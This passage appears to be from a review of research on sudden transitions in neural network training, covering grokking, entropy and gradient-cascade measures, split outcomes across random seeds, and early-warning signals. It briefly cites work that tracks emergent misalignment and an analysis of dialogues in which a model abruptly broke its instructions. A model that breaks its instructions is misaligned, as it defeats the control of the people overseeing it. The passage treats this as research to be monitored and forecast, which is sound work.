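H is 1 when all directions vary equally and 0 when only one varies. In ten training runs of a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap around to zero at 97, H started near 0.78 and fell to about 0.61 by the time of grokking, which occurred at step 14,360 on average. In every run, H dropped by more than 0.05 within about 1,000 steps at some point before grokking. This drop came an average of 1,020 steps before grokking.

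H averaged 0.609 at the moment of grokking, and Truong and colleagues call this value a critical threshold that H crosses beforehand. But H at that moment ranged from 0.584 to 0.654 across runs, so some runs generalized before H had fallen to 0.609.

They also fit the remaining time until grokking as proportional to (H − 0.609)^1.65 and describe this as consistent with critical slowing down, in which H should approach its final value more and more slowly near a critical point. But the formula implies that H falls faster as it nears the threshold of 0.609. Falling from 0.78 to 0.695, halfway to the threshold, would take about 9,000 steps, and falling the rest of the way would take only about 4,200.

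An intervention gives better evidence that entropy matters. During training, the researchers mixed 10% of another example's activation into each example's activation, which slows the fall in the entropy H. This delayed grokking by about 5,000 steps, and by 8,300 when they also made the overall size of the weights change as it normally would. They acknowledge that mixing activations could slow learning in other ways.

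*Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026) measures the gradient instead. The method places the gradient's components on a random graph, lets the largest 10% pass part of their value to their neighbors, and counts the updates in the cascade that follows. The size of the largest cascade grows with the number of weights N as N^D, and Wang tracks the exponent D over training. D is 1 for random, uncorrelated gradients.

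In transformers learning addition modulo 59, D was 1.12 before grokking and 0.92 after. With ten times as many weights, the largest cascade would be about 13 times as large before the transition and 8 times as large after it. In small networks learning XOR, D rose from below 1 to above 1. Runs that never grokked stayed above 1, and they already differed from the others 100 to 200 epochs before the change in accuracy.

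A value of D near 1 doesn't mean that one equation governs training, because D doesn't count variables, even though it is called a dimension. Estimating D also requires models of several sizes, so it describes a set of networks. Wang could see the crossing only after lining up the networks' training histories by the moment each one grokked, which isn't known in advance. The XOR task has only four possible inputs, and training used all of them, so its sudden change isn't delayed generalization.

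### Two groups of outcomes across random seeds

Most studies plot one run per setting, which hides how much runs differ. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) trained small transformers from 200 random seeds at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that generalized well and a group that did poorly. As the models grew, the most common result jumped abruptly, while the share of successful runs rose mostly gradually. A researcher with one run per size could see a sudden jump or a smooth improvement, depending on the seeds.

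They found the same pattern in a pretrained model. They made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, randomly reset the last attention layer and the output layer of each, and retrained them on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. With 5% MMLU data, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20% MMLU data, all the copies scored around 25% or higher. The jump therefore comes mostly from learning to answer in the right format, and only partly from knowledge.

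A steep readout doesn't fully explain why the runs fall into two groups. When Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy on the addition task with the loss on the worst-predicted digit, the runs still formed clusters. The distribution of loss on the MMLU questions across runs also had two peaks (p < 0.001), while that of the ordinary training loss had one.

These are the best data here for the idea that networks fall into distinct states, but two peaks can also appear because runs change at different times. For example, every run might follow the same smooth curve and take 220 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, but start rising at times spread evenly over 2,000 steps. Halfway through, only about 11% of runs would be between 10% and 90%, so the results would have two peaks even though every run would end in the same place. Zhao and colleagues trained the addition models until they had converged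 on the training data, which makes this explanation less likely. It remains possible because a network can change long after it has fitted its training data, as grokking shows.

In the addition task, the second group appeared abruptly when the models reached three layers or two attention heads per layer. A fold would have this effect because it creates a new stable state at a threshold. But the number of layers can change only in whole steps, so it is hard to tell whether the change is sudden. The share of training data is a better control parameter because an experimenter can vary it finely. To test whether the two groups are separate attractors, an experimenter could keep training both at a fixed share and check whether the models in each group return to that group after small changes to their weights.

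### Testing early-warning signals

Critical slowing down occurs in at least one system involving a language model. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) varies the sampling temperature, which serves as the control parameter, and tracks how often a proper noun appears at each position in the generated text. The frequency settles at different values for low and high temperatures, and takes longest to settle at temperatures in between. The effect is absent in an untrained model and first appears after roughly 100 training steps. It concerns text generation with fixed weights, so it doesn't provide a warning of changes during training.

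Evidence from conversations is more limited. *From Drift to Snap*, an exploratory analysis of 26 dialogues with one family of models, found no rise in variance before a model abruptly broke its instructions. This result is consistent with a noise-driven jump or a change in the prompts, but also with a rise in variance too small to detect in so few dialogues.

For training, the LessWrong post proposes a signal based on a fixed set of test examples. Researchers record the loss on each example over a sliding window of training steps and compute the covariance matrix of the losses. The signal is the variance of that matrix's eigenvalues. For three examples, it is 0 if the losses fluctuate independently, with eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 1, and 1.62 if they move almost in step, with eigenvalues of 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The idea is that a new skill affects many examples at once, so their losses should begin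 to move together before the skill works.

The post reports that this gave early warning of grokking, emergent misalignment, the formation of pattern-copying attention heads and transitions in linear networks. All of these transitions were already known, so the tests provide little evidence of how often the signal appears when nothing sudden follows. A reader asked whether gradual learning would also trigger it, and the reasoning behind the signal doesn't obviously rule this out. The signal also depends on choosing examples that the new behavior affects, which is difficult when nobody knows what the behavior will be.

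Other proposed signals have the same weakness or worse ones. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports that curvature rises 600 to 1,600 steps before grokking on arithmetic tasks. Across 43 runs, the lead time grew as the grokking time to the power 1.27, with an R² of 0.97. But learning rates varied 300-fold across those runs, and a lower learning rate lengthens every interval in training, so a close relation between lead time and grokking time is unsurprising. Artificially increasing the curvature did not make the networks grok sooner, so curvature may be a symptom rather than a cause.

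Truong and colleagues report a false alarm in a network without attention. The entropy H fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below their threshold, but the network still had not generalized after 80,000 steps. On a task of combining permutations, all ten runs grokked, but the entropy fell early enough to detect in only five. They attribute the five misses to a detection window that was long compared with the time to grokking. Their forecasts have an average error of about 4%, but only at the last measurement before the event. For an individual run, they recommend an interval of 6,000 steps either way, which is wide for an event around step 14,000.

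*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) sets a higher standard, with forecasts for individual seeds made in advance, calibrated intervals and measured false-alarm rates. It objects that the signal described in the LessWrong post came with no lead time, no false-alarm rate and no comparison with simpler predictors. The paper's own spectral indicator, which needs no labeled data, looked useful at first but failed a confirmation test.

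It also notes that batch size, context length and simple statistics of the data can predict when the pattern-copying heads form. In all five Pythia models it examined, the jump came at the same number of training tokens. An alarm is useful only if it improves on a prediction like this, which requires no monitoring.

False alarms matter more when sudden changes are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 training runs contain a sudden change, and an alarm goes off in 90% of those runs and 10% of the others. It would go off in 140 runs, and 95 of those alarms would be false.
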